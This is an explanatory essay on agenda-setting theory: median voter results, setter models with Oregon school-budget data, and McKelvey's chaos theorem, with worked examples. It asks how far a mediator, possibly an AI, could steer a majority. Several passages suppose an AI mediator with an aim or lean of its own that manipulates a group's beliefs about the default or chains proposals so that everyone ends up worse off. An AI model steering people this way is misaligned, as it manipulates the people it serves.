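# How far an AI mediator could lead a majority by repeated proposals

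## Repeated proposals, majority votes and the spatial model

Agenda-setting power is the influence over a group's decision that comes from choosing what the group votes on. Economists and political scientists have modelled it for half a century, mostly with legislatures and committee chairs in mind. A mediator, whether a person or an AI system, can also have this power. The mediator writes a proposal, the group votes on it, and the mediator revises it in response to the vote. How far could a mediator lead a majority by repeating this process? In particular, could it bring people to an outcome that few or none of them would have chosen over their starting point?

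Suppose five neighbours must choose a housing plan for an empty site. They disagree about how many homes to build and what share of them to let below market rent. Each tells the mediator their preferred plan.

| Neighbour | Homes | Share below market rent |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 50 | 50% |
| Bill | 20 | 40% |
| Cara | 80 | 60% |
| Dan | 60 | 20% |
| Eve | 40 | 80% |

If they agree on nothing, the developer will build what the council has already permitted, 80 homes with 20% below market rent. The mediator proposes 30 homes with 70% below market rent. Ann, Bill and Eve vote for this plan and it passes. Cara complains that it has far too few homes, and Dan that the below-market share is far too high, so the mediator proposes 50 homes with 60%. Ann, Cara and Dan vote for the revised plan, and it replaces the first one. Both votes were three to two, but Bill and Eve, who had helped pass the first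 plan, lost the second vote. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI mediator, the Habermas Machine, that drafts and refines group statements in a loop much like this one.

### Plans as points on a map

Theorists predict such votes by treating every possible plan as a point in a space with one axis for each issue. Here the space is a flat map, with the number of homes running from left to right and the below-market share from bottom to top. A voter's *ideal point* is the plan that the voter likes best, so the table lists five ideal points. Theorists usually also assume that a voter prefers whichever of two plans is closer to his or her ideal point in straight-line distance. If one home and one percentage point each count as one unit, Bill's ideal point is about 63 units from the permitted plan and about 32 from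 the mediator's first proposal, so he votes for the proposal.

Miller (2014), in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, traces this model to Duncan Black, who in the 1940s tried to build a "pure science of politics" by drawing committee motions as points. Straight-line distance doesn't match real opinions exactly, because people may care much more about, say, rents than the number of homes. But several of the main results need only the weaker assumption that, along any straight line through the map, a voter has one favourite spot and likes plans less the further they lie from it in either direction.

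The *default* is the outcome that stands if the current proposal fails. It begins as the permitted plan, and each proposal that passes becomes the new default. The *win set* of a plan contains every outcome that a majority prefers to it. Both of the mediator's proposals are in the permitted plan's win set. The *core* is the set of all plans with empty win sets. Once the default is in the core, a mediator can't move the group any further, at least while people simply vote for the plan they prefer. If the core is empty, some majority always prefers another outcome to the one the group has just agreed on.

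### One issue is safe

Suppose the neighbours disagree only about the number of homes. They want 20, 40, 50, 60 and 80, so Ann, who wants 50, is the median voter. Any larger number loses to 50 because Ann, Bill and Eve want 50 or fewer, and any smaller number loses because Ann, Cara and Dan want 50 or more. Black's median voter theorem is the general result that the median voter's ideal point beats every alternative when an odd number of voters decide a single issue and each voter's preference falls away on both sides of a peak.

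The result still holds when the mediator makes a series of proposals. When each person votes for the nearer number, the majority always sides with Ann, so every proposal that passes must be closer to her figure of 50 than the one before. Starting from 80 homes, the mediator could still stop at 70, or jump to 25, which Ann, Bill and Eve prefer to 80. But it could never take the group more than 30 homes away from Ann's figure, and if anyone proposed 50, that proposal would pass and nothing could beat it afterwards.

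### Why a second issue usually removes the safe point

With more than one issue, majority preferences can form a cycle. Theorists have known since Condorcet's work in the eighteenth century that this can happen even when every voter has a consistent ranking (Chung and Duggan, 2020, *A Formal Theory of Democratic Deliberation*). Three voters and three plans are enough to produce a cycle. The table below shows each voter's ranking in brackets, best plan first.

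| Vote | Voter 1 (Z, X, Y) | Voter 2 (X, Y, Z) | Voter 3 (Y, Z, X) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X against Y | X | X | Y | X wins 2–1 |
| Y against Z | Z | Y | Y | Y wins 2–1 |
| Z against X | Z | X | Z | Z wins 2–1 |

X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X. This is a *majority cycle*, and none of the plans in it can be called the group's choice. It could not arise if the three plans lay along a single line and each voter liked plans less the further they lay, in either direction, from a favorite point. One plan would then lie between the other two, and nobody would rank it last. In the table, however, every plan is somebody's last choice. On a map with two axes, three plans can form a triangle, so that none lies between the other two.

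A 1967 result by Charles Plott led theorists to expect cycles to be common, not just possible. The voters have a median on any straight line across the map, just as they do on a single issue, and that median beats every other point on the line. A plan is therefore unbeaten only if it is the median on every line that passes through it. Plott showed that, with an odd number of voters, a point is unbeaten if one voter's ideal point lies on it and the remaining voters can be paired so that each pair's ideal points lie on a straight line through it, on opposite sides.

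The five neighbours happen to meet this condition. Bill's and Cara's ideal points lie directly opposite each other across Ann's, and so do Dan's and Eve's. Any change to Ann's plan of 50 homes and 50% that brings it closer to Bill's ideal point takes it further from Cara's, and the same holds for Dan and Eve. A rival plan can therefore win at most one vote from each pair. Two votes out of five are not a majority, so no rival can defeat Ann's plan.

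Suppose Cara changes just one number, asking for 70% below market rent instead of 60%. The mediator can now propose 48 homes with 54%, which Bill, Cara and Eve each find slightly closer to their wishes than Ann's plan, so it passes by three to two. A proposal of 52 homes with 48% then beats that plan with the votes of Ann, Cara and Dan. Ann's original plan in turn beats 52 homes with 48%, with the votes of Ann, Bill and Eve. The group is back where it started after three votes, although everyone voted honestly. This cycle could not have started when Cara wanted 60%, because she would have voted against the first proposal.

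Ann's plan can now be beaten because Cara moved off the straight line through Bill and Ann. Had she moved further out along that line, to 110 homes and 70%, the pairing would have held and Ann's plan would still beat every other plan. Leaving the line by one percentage point is enough to break the pairing. Every plan on the map can then be beaten, because an unbeaten plan must be some voter's ideal point, and none of the other four ideal points has voters lined up on both sides of it. Different majorities now favor changes in different directions. In Miller's five-voter example, the win set of one plan has four separate petals, each belonging to a different majority of three.

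Real opinions will hardly ever pair off exactly, so when there are several issues the core is empty except in special cases that a slight change in opinions would upset. Chung and Duggan state the result in this form. A large number of voters does not solve the problem by itself. *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions* (McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar, 1980) extends Plott's condition to a population so large that it forms a continuous distribution. A point is unbeaten only if, for any cone of directions, exactly as many voters want to move away from it within that cone as within the opposite one.

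There are exceptions, and they matter for small groups. Miller notes that if several voters share the ideal point in question, exact pairing is unnecessary. It is enough that fewer than half of the ideal points lie on each side of any line through that point. An even number of voters can also produce a stable point on a two-issue map. If four voters sit at the corners of a four-sided figure, a rival to the plan where the diagonals cross can win at most one voter from each diagonal. Two votes out of four is not a majority, and small changes of opinion do not alter this. However, Tovey, of Georgia Tech, proved that the probability of instability converges rapidly to one as the number of voters grows.

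We can't tell from an empty core alone how far a group can move. In the neighbours' circle, no plan was more than five units from Ann's. Miller notes the puzzle that majority rule is entirely orderly under perfect symmetry but seems to become chaotic with the slightest disturbance. Theorists have disagreed mainly about whether a mediator could use many small openings to move a group a long way.

### Setters, agendas and foresight

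The formal models have a *setter* in place of a mediator. The setter alone decides what comes to a vote, and has a favourite outcome. A mediator may or may not fit that description. A human mediator could have a private stake in the site, and an AI mediator could in principle have an aim of its own, or could have one that its developers gave it. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe the Habermas Machine as designed to find common ground, which is an aim but not a preference for one side of a dispute.

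A mediator with no favourite outcome can also lean in some direction because of habits it learned in training. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), groups of three discussed how to divide real money among charities, and some groups had an AI facilitator in the chat. Nobody had told the facilitators to favour any charity, but under one style of facilitation, participants gave one charity a share 5.5 percentage points lower than participants in unaided groups did. Judging by the transcripts, this may have happened because the facilitators kept restating splits that participants had suggested, which gave weight to unusual ones. This was an exploratory analysis across nine charities, and the groups were not voting on proposals that the facilitator had written, so it is little more than evidence that a tendency can exist without an aim. Theorems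 about setters concern what an actor with an aim could achieve, and nobody can infer from them what an existing AI system intends.

What a setter could achieve depends a good deal on when it chooses its proposals. Under a *fixed agenda*, the setter announces the whole list before voting starts and keeps to it. Under a *real-time agenda*, the setter chooses each proposal after seeing the last vote. Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo complained in *Democratic Policy Making with Real-Time Agenda Setting* (2002) that earlier theorists had nearly always assumed a fixed agenda, although many institutions work differently. In the US Congress, for example, once four amendments are waiting, members must vote before anyone can offer another. A mediator who revises proposals in response to votes is using a real-time agenda.

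A mediator that decides on its proposals as it goes can adapt, but that does not necessarily make it more powerful than one with a fixed list. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022) point out in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* that a setter with a fixed list can commit to a proposal she would no longer want to make when its turn comes, and that this commitment can affect how people vote earlier on. A setter who decides as she goes cannot credibly make such a commitment.

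A *myopic voter* compares only the current proposal and the current default, which the literature calls sincere voting. A *far-sighted voter*, whom the literature calls "sophisticated", considers the final outcomes that acceptance and rejection would lead to, and votes for the one they prefer.

Ali and colleagues give an example in which this changes the outcome. Add a fourth plan, W, to the three-voter cycle above. From best to worst, voter 1 now ranks the plans Z, W, X, Y; voter 2 ranks them X, Y, Z, W; and voter 3 ranks them Y, Z, W, X. The default is Z, the setter's favourite is W, and the setter announces a fixed list of proposals in the order Y, X, W. Myopic voters pass all three. Y beats Z with the votes of 2 and 3, X beats Y with the votes of 1 and 2, and W beats X with the votes of 1 and 3. The group ends up with W, although all three voters prefer Z.

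Far-sighted voters facing the same list would reject X in the second vote. Voter 2 likes X best but foresees that X would lose to W in the last round, whereas Y would beat W. So voter 2 votes against X, voter 3 does the same, and the group ends up with Y.

The main positions on a setter's power rest on different assumptions about the voters and the agenda. Romer and Rosenthal (1978) considered a single proposal and argued that the setter gains when the majority dislikes the default. McKelvey's chaos theorem (1976) implies that a setter could lead myopic voters almost anywhere through a long series of proposals. Miller replies that geometry can keep each outward step short, and Shepsle and Weingast (1984) argued that far-sighted voters facing a fixed agenda limit where the setter can take them. Ali and colleagues let the setter choose the agenda in real time, and find that in many problems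 with several issues even far-sighted voters end up with the setter's favourite outcome.

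## The view that a mediator's power comes from a bad default

A setter who makes a single proposal can move a group far from what its median voter wants if most of the group dislike what will happen when they vote no. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modeled this for local public spending. An official, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget and residents vote yes or no. If they vote no, a budget set by law takes effect. The official knows everyone's preferences and wants to spend as much as possible. Nobody else can propose an alternative, so residents who want a smaller budget can't hold out for one.

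### How far one proposal can go

Suppose the neighbours have settled the number of homes and now have to decide only the below-market share. They want 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 80%, so Ann is again the median voter, at 50%. The default is 20%, as in the permitted plan, and the setter wants 90%. Ann prefers any share between 20% and 80% to the default, because it is closer to 50%. At exactly 80% she is indifferent, and Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter votes yes. Cara and Eve want higher shares than Ann and prefer 80% to 20%, so a proposal of 80% passes by three to two. A proposal of 81% would lose Ann's vote and fail.

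The median voter's ideal point is *m*, the default is *q* and the setter's favourite is *s*, where *q* < *m* < *s*. The median voter accepts anything up to 2*m* − *q*, which is as far above *m* as the default is below it. The setter's best passing proposal is therefore the smaller of *s* and 2*m* − *q*. The table applies this to the neighbours, with *m* at 50% and *s* at 90%.

| Default | Highest share that can pass | Outcome |
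|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 90% |
| 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 45% | 55% | 55% |
| 60% | Nothing above 60% | 60% |

The setter moves the group by 60 points from a default of 20%, but by only 10 from a default of 45%. The setter can go as far above Ann's figure as the default is below it, up to the setter's own favourite. When the default lies between Ann's figure and the setter's favourite, as in the last row, the setter can't improve on the default.

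None of this requires a majority cycle. Ann's 50% would still win if anyone else could propose it. More rounds wouldn't help a setter who knows what the neighbours want, because once 80% is the default, only lower shares can beat it.

Even with a bad default, a setter can only pass a proposal that a majority likes at least as much as the default. But it can pass one that every voter would like to change. Romer and Rosenthal give the example of three voters deciding how much to spend on replacing an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more the highway department can get approved. If the bridge is bad enough, the voters approve more than any of them wanted to spend.

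The formula depends on voters disliking a share ten points too high exactly as much as one ten points too low. Without that symmetry, the median voter may not be the decisive one, and in the bridge example the decisive voter changes several times as the old bridge improves. Even without symmetry, a lower default never reduces what the setter can pass, so long as each voter's preference has a single peak and the default is below the median voter's favourite.

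Romer and Rosenthal therefore concluded that a reform then before the US Congress could work against its supporters' aim of cutting waste. The reform would have reviewed federal programmes from a base of zero every five years. If most members want to keep a programme, the prospect of its budget falling to zero may help the agency win a larger one.

### School budgets in Oregon

If proposals competed freely, the median voter's favourite would win and the default would make no difference. Oregon's school districts offered a way to test this. State law let each district raise a set amount without a vote, based on its 1916 spending and growing by 6% a year. Voters had to approve anything above that amount, so it was the default when they rejected a budget. Officials could not change it, and it varied widely between districts. In many districts it was too low to run the schools, and in some, schools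 closed for several months because voters rejected the budgets.

Romer and Rosenthal (1982) and Filimon and colleagues (1982) found that the usual median-voter equation explained spending significantly better when it included the default. Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, then modelled both proposals and votes in 111 districts for the 1971–72 school year, controlling for household income, the local tax cost of each extra dollar per student and the number of students per household. The first proposals averaged $957 per student. They estimated that a default below about $211 per student was too low to keep schools open, and that districts with defaults just below this threshold proposed about 14% more than districts with defaults just above it (roughly 4% to 25%, based on the standard error).

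Above the threshold, the results fit the simple formula less well. A 10% higher default went with a proposal almost 2% higher, although the formula predicts a lower one. Romer and Rosenthal had already argued that a higher default could raise or lower the proposal if officials are unsure who will vote. So the Oregon data are decent evidence that the threat of closed schools raised budgets, but they don't confirm the point-for-point trade-off in the table.

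Voters' beliefs about the default also mattered. Districts received state aid, averaging $229 per student, whether or not their budgets passed. Ladha and colleagues estimated that voters acted as if about 97% of this money did not exist. If voters had counted it, nearly every district would have been above the threshold. Officials apparently benefited from a default that looked worse than it was, although this is inferred from spending and nobody had asked the voters what they knew.

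The 1916 base was not random, and districts with a low base may have differed in ways that the equations missed. A later change in the law helps with this problem, because fixed differences between districts can't easily explain an effect that came with a new rule. Between 1987 and 1990 Oregon gave every district a default of at least its previous year's spending, without adjusting for inflation. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that this "safety net" sharply limited officials' ability to use the default as a threat.

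Budgets also depend on what residents want and on who proposes them, and an official who could exploit a bad default may not do so. Stevens and Mason (1996), in *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, studied Oregon districts between 1981 and 1986 and found that both the median voter's characteristics and school boards' decisions mattered. In New York, Romer, Rosenthal and Munley examined 544 districts and found that large ones behaved more like budget-maximisers, while small ones proposed budgets closer to what the median voter wanted.

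### Trying again after a defeat

Oregon officials could put a budget to the vote more than once. Of the 111 districts, 69 passed one at the first attempt, 25 at the second, 13 at the third and 4 at the fourth. Romer and Rosenthal had analysed how a setter should use such a sequence in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (1979). In their model, the default stays the same and the process ends when a proposal passes. The setter knows what residents want and how likely each is to vote, but not who will turn up. Residents vote on each proposal without considering later ones. Under these assumptions, a setter who wants the highest budget on average should start high and lower the proposal after each defeat.

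For example, suppose the default is again 20% and that, because turnout varies, a proposal of 60% passes nine times in ten and one of 80% passes half the time. On the last attempt, proposing 60% gives an average outcome of 56% and proposing 80% gives 50%, so the setter should propose 60%. On the attempt before that, a failed proposal leaves the setter with an expected outcome of 56% instead of the 20% default. Proposing 80% first therefore gives an average of 68%, against just under 60% for proposing 60% first.

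Oregon's officials don't seem to have done this. Of the 42 districts whose first budget failed, 16 proposed the same amount again, three asked for slightly more, and only ten cut the amount by more than 2%. Ladha and colleagues also found no clear sign that officials learned from the size of a defeat, though with so few repeat votes they could easily have missed a modest effect.

Officials may have expected a different electorate the second time. Ladha and colleagues cite Rubinfeld's study of a Michigan district where a budget failed and then passed unchanged after more women with school-age children voted. In some Oregon districts, the number of no votes fell even though turnout rose substantially, which suggests that some people changed their minds as closure came nearer. If so, a setter can gain from a second vote on the same proposal, because the first defeat makes the default seem more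 likely to happen.

### When voters hold out for a better offer

A far-sighted voter who expects another proposal has no reason to compare the current one with the default. A monopolist who sells a durable good faces the same problem. Patient customers wait if they expect the price to fall, and Ronald Coase argued in 1972 that the seller then couldn't charge more than the cost of production. A setter who doesn't know what voters want is in a similar position, since each rejection suggests that it asked for too much and should now ask for less.

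Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2022) analyse when this destroys the setter's advantage in *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*. In an example with the same structure, the default is 0% and the setter wants 100%. Ann, still the median voter, wants either 40% or 60%, and the setter doesn't know which. She would accept at most 80% over the default if she wants 40%, but would accept 100% if she wants 60%. The setter could propose 100% and drop to 80% if that fails. But if Ann wants 60%, she can foresee this, and she prefers 80% to 100%, so she votes no and waits. As long as she doesn't much mind waiting, the setter gets no more than 80%.

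Waiting is less attractive to voters if the next proposal would miss their preferred level on the other side. Suppose the median voter wants either 20% or 60%. After a rejection, the setter would propose 40%, the most that a voter who wants 20% would accept. A voter who wants 60% does no better with 40% than with 80%, so the setter can open with 80% and get it. If the setter thinks there is a two-in-five chance that the median is 60%, the two proposals give it an expected 56%, compared with 40% from its best single proposal. *The Coase Conjecture and Agreement Rules in Policy Bargaining* (Evdokimov, 2022) proves a result of this kind for a setter with two attempts. In effect, the proposal that voters expect next replaces the default in the formula, which gives 2 × 60 − 40 = 80.

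Ali, Kartik and Kleiner also found a way for the setter to profit when the two possible ideal points are close together, which they call "leapfrogging". In the case where Ann wants 40% or 60%, the setter first proposes just under 20%. If Ann wants 40%, she accepts, because she expects a proposal of 100% to follow and would like that even less than the default. If she wants 60%, she refuses, because 100% is no further from her figure than 20% is. The setter then knows that she wants 60%, so it proposes 100% and has no reason to come down. She accepts because the default is worse. If there is a four-in-five chance that she wants 60%, the setter gets about 84% on average, compared with 80% from a proposal that Ann would accept in either case.

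More generally, under certain conditions there is an equilibrium in which a patient setter with unlimited attempts can provably do almost as well as one who could commit to a whole plan in advance. In another equilibrium, voters expect the setter to open high and compromise quickly, and it does. The median voter then gets something close to her favourite outcome unless her views are extreme, and in some cases the setter would have done better with a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal. The theory doesn't determine which equilibrium a real group would reach.

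Limiting the number of attempts helps the setter, because after the last one voters have nothing to wait for. Rosenthal and Zame (2022) found in *Sequential referenda with sophisticated voters* that a setter with two attempts never does worse than a setter with one and sometimes does better. Voters' foresight eliminates the benefit for some distributions of preferences and increases it for others. Voters may also gain from the second attempt, since their interests and the setter's are not directly opposed.

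Some evidence suggests that voters rarely hold out in practice. Evdokimov reports that New York held about 750 school budget votes a year and that voters rejected between 0.7% and 2.4% of initial budgets each year from 2015 to 2019, even though a rejection normally led to a revised proposal. However, officials may have asked for less because they knew voters could refuse.

These models differ from mediation in ways that could matter a good deal. Ali, Kartik and Kleiner extend their result to majority voting only when the setter learns nothing beyond whether each proposal passed, but a mediator will usually also see the vote count and hear objections. Evdokimov lets the setter see how many people voted yes, and finds a range of possible outcomes whenever a proposal needs at least two votes, partly because people can use their votes to influence the next proposal.

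In both models, the first proposal to pass is also final. Leapfrogging would fail in the example if the mediator kept revising proposals after they passed. If Ann wanted 60%, she could vote for the opening proposal of about 20% and let the mediator conclude that she wanted 40%. The mediator would then propose about 60%, the most that a voter who wanted 40% would accept over 20%, and Ann would get what she wanted.

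### When a group believes that rejection means no agreement

Suppose a mediator who privately wants 90% tells the neighbours that its draft is final. If they believe a no vote would end the talks and leave them with the permitted 20%, the mediator can get 80% through. If they think the council would step in and impose 45%, it can get only 55%. If they expect another draft at 50% and don't mind waiting, Ann will refuse everything else. The neighbours' preferences and the mediator's aim are the same in all three cases. The outcome changes by up to 30 points depending on what the neighbours think would follow a no vote, which they may have heard from the mediator.

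People may also dislike failing to agree for its own sake, especially after hours of discussion. If Ann finds that as bad as a plan 40 points from her figure, she will accept anything up to 90%, the mediator's favourite. In Romer and Rosenthal's analysis, when the default becomes worse for everyone, for whatever reason, the setter can pass at least as much as before.

A terrible default gives a mediator little power if nobody expects it to happen. Kiewiet and McCubbins, in *Presidential Influence on Congressional Appropriations Decisions*, make this point about US federal agencies, whose annual funding formally drops to zero if Congress passes no budget for them. Congress routinely passes stopgap funding instead, usually at the previous year's rate or at a lower figure from a pending bill. The committee that writes the budgets can't extract much by threatening zero funding, because its own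 members rarely want that either. A mediator whose job is to find agreement has a similar problem, because the neighbours may reasonably suspect that it would rather write another draft than let the talks collapse, unless a deadline rules out more drafts.

The neighbours also need to be able to tell what share a text would produce. *The effect of information on voting behavior and electoral outcomes* (Lupia, 1994) models voters who know the default but can't see what the proposal contains. The setter then does best to propose its own favourite, and the voters have to judge the proposal by what they expect such a setter to want.

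If the mediator has no favourite, a bad default doesn't pull the text in any particular direction, but it makes a yes vote less informative. Against a default of 20%, any share above 20% and up to 80% would pass, so a yes vote doesn't show whether the text is close to Ann's 50%. An unintended lean of about five points, like the one Parisi and colleagues measured in their charity experiment, could easily pass such a vote unnoticed.

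## The view that a sequence of proposals can lead a majority almost anywhere

Romer and Rosenthal's setter gains from a default that most voters dislike. If the setter can hold several votes, and each plan that passes becomes the new default, it can create such a default itself. The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in the 1970s that when a group decides several issues at once, a sequence of majority votes can usually lead from any plan to almost any other. The sequence can even end at a plan that every voter likes less than the one they started with.

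McKelvey was answering the economist Gordon Tullock, who had argued in 1967 that majority cycles were not a serious problem for democracy. Tullock accepted that cycles exist but thought they would generally stay within a small area of the map, as the neighbours' three-vote circle around Ann's plan did. Law & Liberty's *Federalist 10 and the Chaos Theorem, Part I* notes that he argued from illustrations, without a systematic proof. If Tullock had been right, a mediator could generally have led a majority only around that small area.

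### What McKelvey and Schofield proved

In *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976), McKelvey assumed that there are at least two issues, that each voter prefers whichever plan is closer to their ideal point in straight-line distance, and that every plan can be beaten. He proved that for any two plans, *x* and *y*, a finite list of plans leads from *x* to *y*, with each plan beating the one before it by majority vote. Another list leads back from *y* to *x*, so all the plans belong to a single majority cycle.

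With an odd number of voters, either some plan is unbeaten and there are no cycles, or the cycle covers the whole map. So when Cara changed her preferred share from 60% to 70%, she created paths from Ann's plan to every other point, although McKelvey's theorem does not establish how many votes they would take.

In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, McKelvey (1979) dropped the assumption about distance. He assumed only that preferences are continuous, so that a tiny change in a plan never causes a sudden jump in how much someone likes it, and that no two voters' preferences coincide throughout any patch of the map, however small. Under these conditions, a majority path connects almost any two plans. If the cycle did not cover the whole map, preferences along its boundary would have to satisfy extremely restrictive conditions.

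The 1979 theorem also covers voting rules other than simple majority, provided that whenever the voters split into two camps, exactly one camp can win. A two-thirds rule doesn't qualify, because both camps can fall short. McKelvey concluded that a group can't usefully shorten its list of options by keeping only the plans that a series of majority votes could reach from every other plan, because nearly all plans would stay on the list.

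Schofield (1978), in *Instability of Simple Dynamic Games*, considered whether a group could move across the map in small steps. He assumed that preferences are smooth enough for calculus to describe how they change from point to point, and gave conditions under which a continuous path exists along which some majority always favours going a little further. Jeffrey Banks later found and corrected mistakes in some of Schofield's proofs.

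The number of issues matters more for drifting than for jumping. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, cite later work by Schofield indicating that continuous paths behave quite differently with two issues than with more. With three voters and two issues, for example, one voter stands between the other two when seen from any plan outside the triangle joining their ideal points. A very small change then passes only if it brings the plan closer to that voter, so a setter who wants to take these three voters far from the triangle has to jump.

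### How a plan can win while moving away from the voters

The jumps rely on median lines. A median line is a straight line across the map with no more than half of the voters on either side. If the number of voters is odd, the voters on the line and those on one side of it together always form a majority.

The default's mirror image across the line is exactly as far from each voter on the line as the default is, and it is closer than the default to each voter on the far side. If the setter proposes a plan just short of the mirror image, everyone on the line or beyond it will prefer that plan to the default, so it passes.

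With one issue, reflecting the status quo across the median gives Romer and Rosenthal's formula for the most extreme proposal that can pass. A single issue has only one median, so the setter can't go further out after one reflection. With two issues, there is a median line in every direction, and the setter can choose a different one for each proposal.

Feld and colleagues define the centre of the group as the middle of the smallest circle that touches every median line. Reflecting the default across a median line moves the plan away from the centre if the centre and the default are on the same side of the line, because the centre is then closer to the default than to its mirror image. If the default is *a* units from the line and the centre is *b* units from it, the square of the plan's distance from the centre rises by 4*ab*. Feld and colleagues show that, unless some plan is unbeaten,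 there is always a median line with the centre and the current default on the same side, so the setter can keep moving the group further out. If a plan is unbeaten, all the median lines pass through it, so it is the centre, *b* is zero for every line, and no reflection moves the plan further from it.

### Four votes that leave everyone worse off

Suppose three neighbours, A, B and C, are choosing a plan for a larger site. A wants 100 homes with 40% of them below market rent, B wants 160 homes with 40% below, and C wants 100 homes, all below. The default is 120 homes with 60% below. Each plan can be written as a point showing its difference from A's favourite, in tens of homes and tens of percentage points. A is at (0, 0), B at (6, 0), C at (0, 6) and the default at (2, 2).

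With three voters, the line through any two ideal points is a median line. The default's mirror image in the line through B and C is (4, 4), so the setter proposes (3.9, 3.9), and B and C vote for it. The setter then reflects this plan in the line through A and B, which gives (3.9, −3.9), and proposes (3.9, −3.8). The setter finds the third proposal by reflecting in the line through B and C, and the fourth by reflecting in the line through A and C. The table shows how far each plan is from each voter's ideal point.

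| Plan | Homes | Below market rent | Distance from A | Distance from B | Distance from C | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2), the default | 120 | 60% | 2.83 | 4.47 | 4.47 | |
| (3.9, 3.9) | 139 | 79% | 5.52 | 4.43 | 4.43 | B and C |
| (3.9, −3.8) | 139 | 2% | 5.45 | 4.34 | 10.55 | A and B |
| (9.7, 2.0) | 197 | 60% | 9.90 | 4.21 | 10.49 | B and C |
| (−9.6, 2.0) | 4 | 60% | 9.81 | 15.73 | 10.40 | A and C |

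The neighbours end up with four homes, although none of them wanted fewer than 100. A is 9.8 units from the outcome instead of 2.8, B is 15.7 instead of 4.5, and C is 10.4 instead of 4.5. All three would rather have kept the default. Economists call such an outcome Pareto-dominated, meaning that some other outcome would be better for at least one person and worse for nobody.

Nobody voted against their own preferences at any stage. In the last vote, A and C had to choose between 197 homes and four, with the same share below market rent. Both wanted 100 homes. Four is 96 away from that and 197 is 97 away, so they voted for four. A bad default gives the setter power, and here the setter's own earlier proposals had made the default bad.

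The losses were much larger than the gains. In each vote, the two people who voted yes gained between 0.04 and 0.14 units, which is less than the equivalent of two homes, while the third person lost between 2.7 and 11.5 units. B voted for the first three plans and gained about 0.27 units in total, then lost 11.5 in the fourth vote.

Few setters would want four homes, but passing that plan can help a setter win a majority for the plan it does want. Suppose the setter's favourite is 50 homes with none below market rent, which is (−5, −4) on the map. This plan would lose to the original default by three votes to none. It beats the four-home plan because it is closer to A (6.4 units instead of 9.8) and to B (11.7 instead of 15.7). Only C prefers the four homes, so the setter reaches its favourite in five votes.

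The same method works in general when the map has no edges. The setter moves the group outward until a majority would prefer the setter's favourite to the group's current position, and then proposes it. In *Richard Drummond McKelvey*, his memoir of his colleague, Palfrey stresses that McKelvey's proof was constructive, meaning that it gave a recipe a clever setter could follow as well as showing that a path must exist. McKelvey published further methods for finding such paths in 1983.

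### What the setter needs

McKelvey claimed in his 1976 paper that it is "theoretically possible to design voting procedures" that lead from any point to any other. *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting*, an online explanation of the theorem, quotes the sentence. Feld and colleagues list several conditions that an agenda setter would need to have this much power, and say that McKelvey "himself recognized" most of them "but did not explore" them. In the example, these conditions are demanding.

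The setter must know the voters' preferences, and must know them precisely to move the group far with each vote. If B's ideal point were actually 158 homes instead of 160, it would be slightly closer to the default than to the first proposal, so B would vote no and the proposal would fail by two to one. The setter could allow for error by stopping further short of each mirror image, but each vote would then move the group less.

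Voters must also act on very small differences. B and C have to support the first proposal for a gain of 0.04 units, which is worth less to B than moving the plan half a home closer to 160. If people would reopen an agreement only for a gain worth at least two homes, all four proposals in the table would fail. Someone who has just reached a compromise might easily want more than that. Again, the setter could offer its supporters more and accept shorter steps.

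McKelvey's voters are myopic. If B knew where the sequence was heading, B would vote against the first proposal and remain 4.5 units from the outcome instead of ending up 15.7 units away. Bernheim and colleagues describe McKelvey's setter as fixing the whole list before voting starts, but seeing the list makes no difference to myopic voters. Feld and colleagues argue that when the setter reveals one proposal at a time, voters have no real alternative to voting myopically. That seems too strong, since voters who know what the setter wants can guess what comes next. However, Ali and colleagues find that even guessing ahead often fails to protect voters from a setter who adapts.

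For a sequence of proposals to lead a majority almost anywhere, there must be no limit on the number of votes or on how much a plan may change between them. The proposals in the table jump from rents 79% below market to 2% below, and from 197 homes to four. A group would probably notice such changes, even if each vote made sense on its own. Feld and colleagues accept McKelvey's theorem but argue that moving far from the center of voters' preferences usually takes an impractical number of votes or large swings like these.

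The range of possible plans may also be too limited. The 1976 theorem applies to a space without edges. If the setter continued outward from the four-home plan by reflecting it in the line through B and C, the next proposal would need about 195% of the homes to be below market rent, which is impossible. Where plans have natural limits, the setter can't reach some of them. For instance, the worst possible plan for a majority can't win a vote against any other plan.

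Finally, the setter needs control over which plans come up and when voting stops, because every plan in the cycle can be beaten, including the setter's favourite. If any of the three neighbours could propose a return to 120 homes with 60%, all three would vote for it, undoing the previous four rounds. The order of votes matters for the same reason. Feld and colleagues point out that Anglo-American parliamentary procedure normally puts the original default to the vote last. Under that rule, the setter can end only at a plan that beats the original default directly, so the earlier votes can't take the setter any further than a single proposal could.

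A mediator may meet this last condition more easily than the chair of a legislature. *Bonding, Structure and the Stability of Political Parties* summarises a common view that the US House of Representatives rarely decides by anything like pure majority rule on the floor, because its structures and procedures restrict the choices. There may be no such restrictions, unless someone adds them, in a process where one mediator writes every draft, each approved draft replaces the last and the mediator declares when the work is finished.

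### What "chaos" means

McKelvey's result, known as the chaos theorem, shows which paths exist. It doesn't imply that a group will follow them, or show how likely it is to take one path over another. Many readers, including some academics, have taken the theorem to predict that majority decisions will be random, a misreading that Law & Liberty corrects. The outcome in the example isn't random, since anyone who knew the three ideal points and the setter's list could predict the result of every vote.

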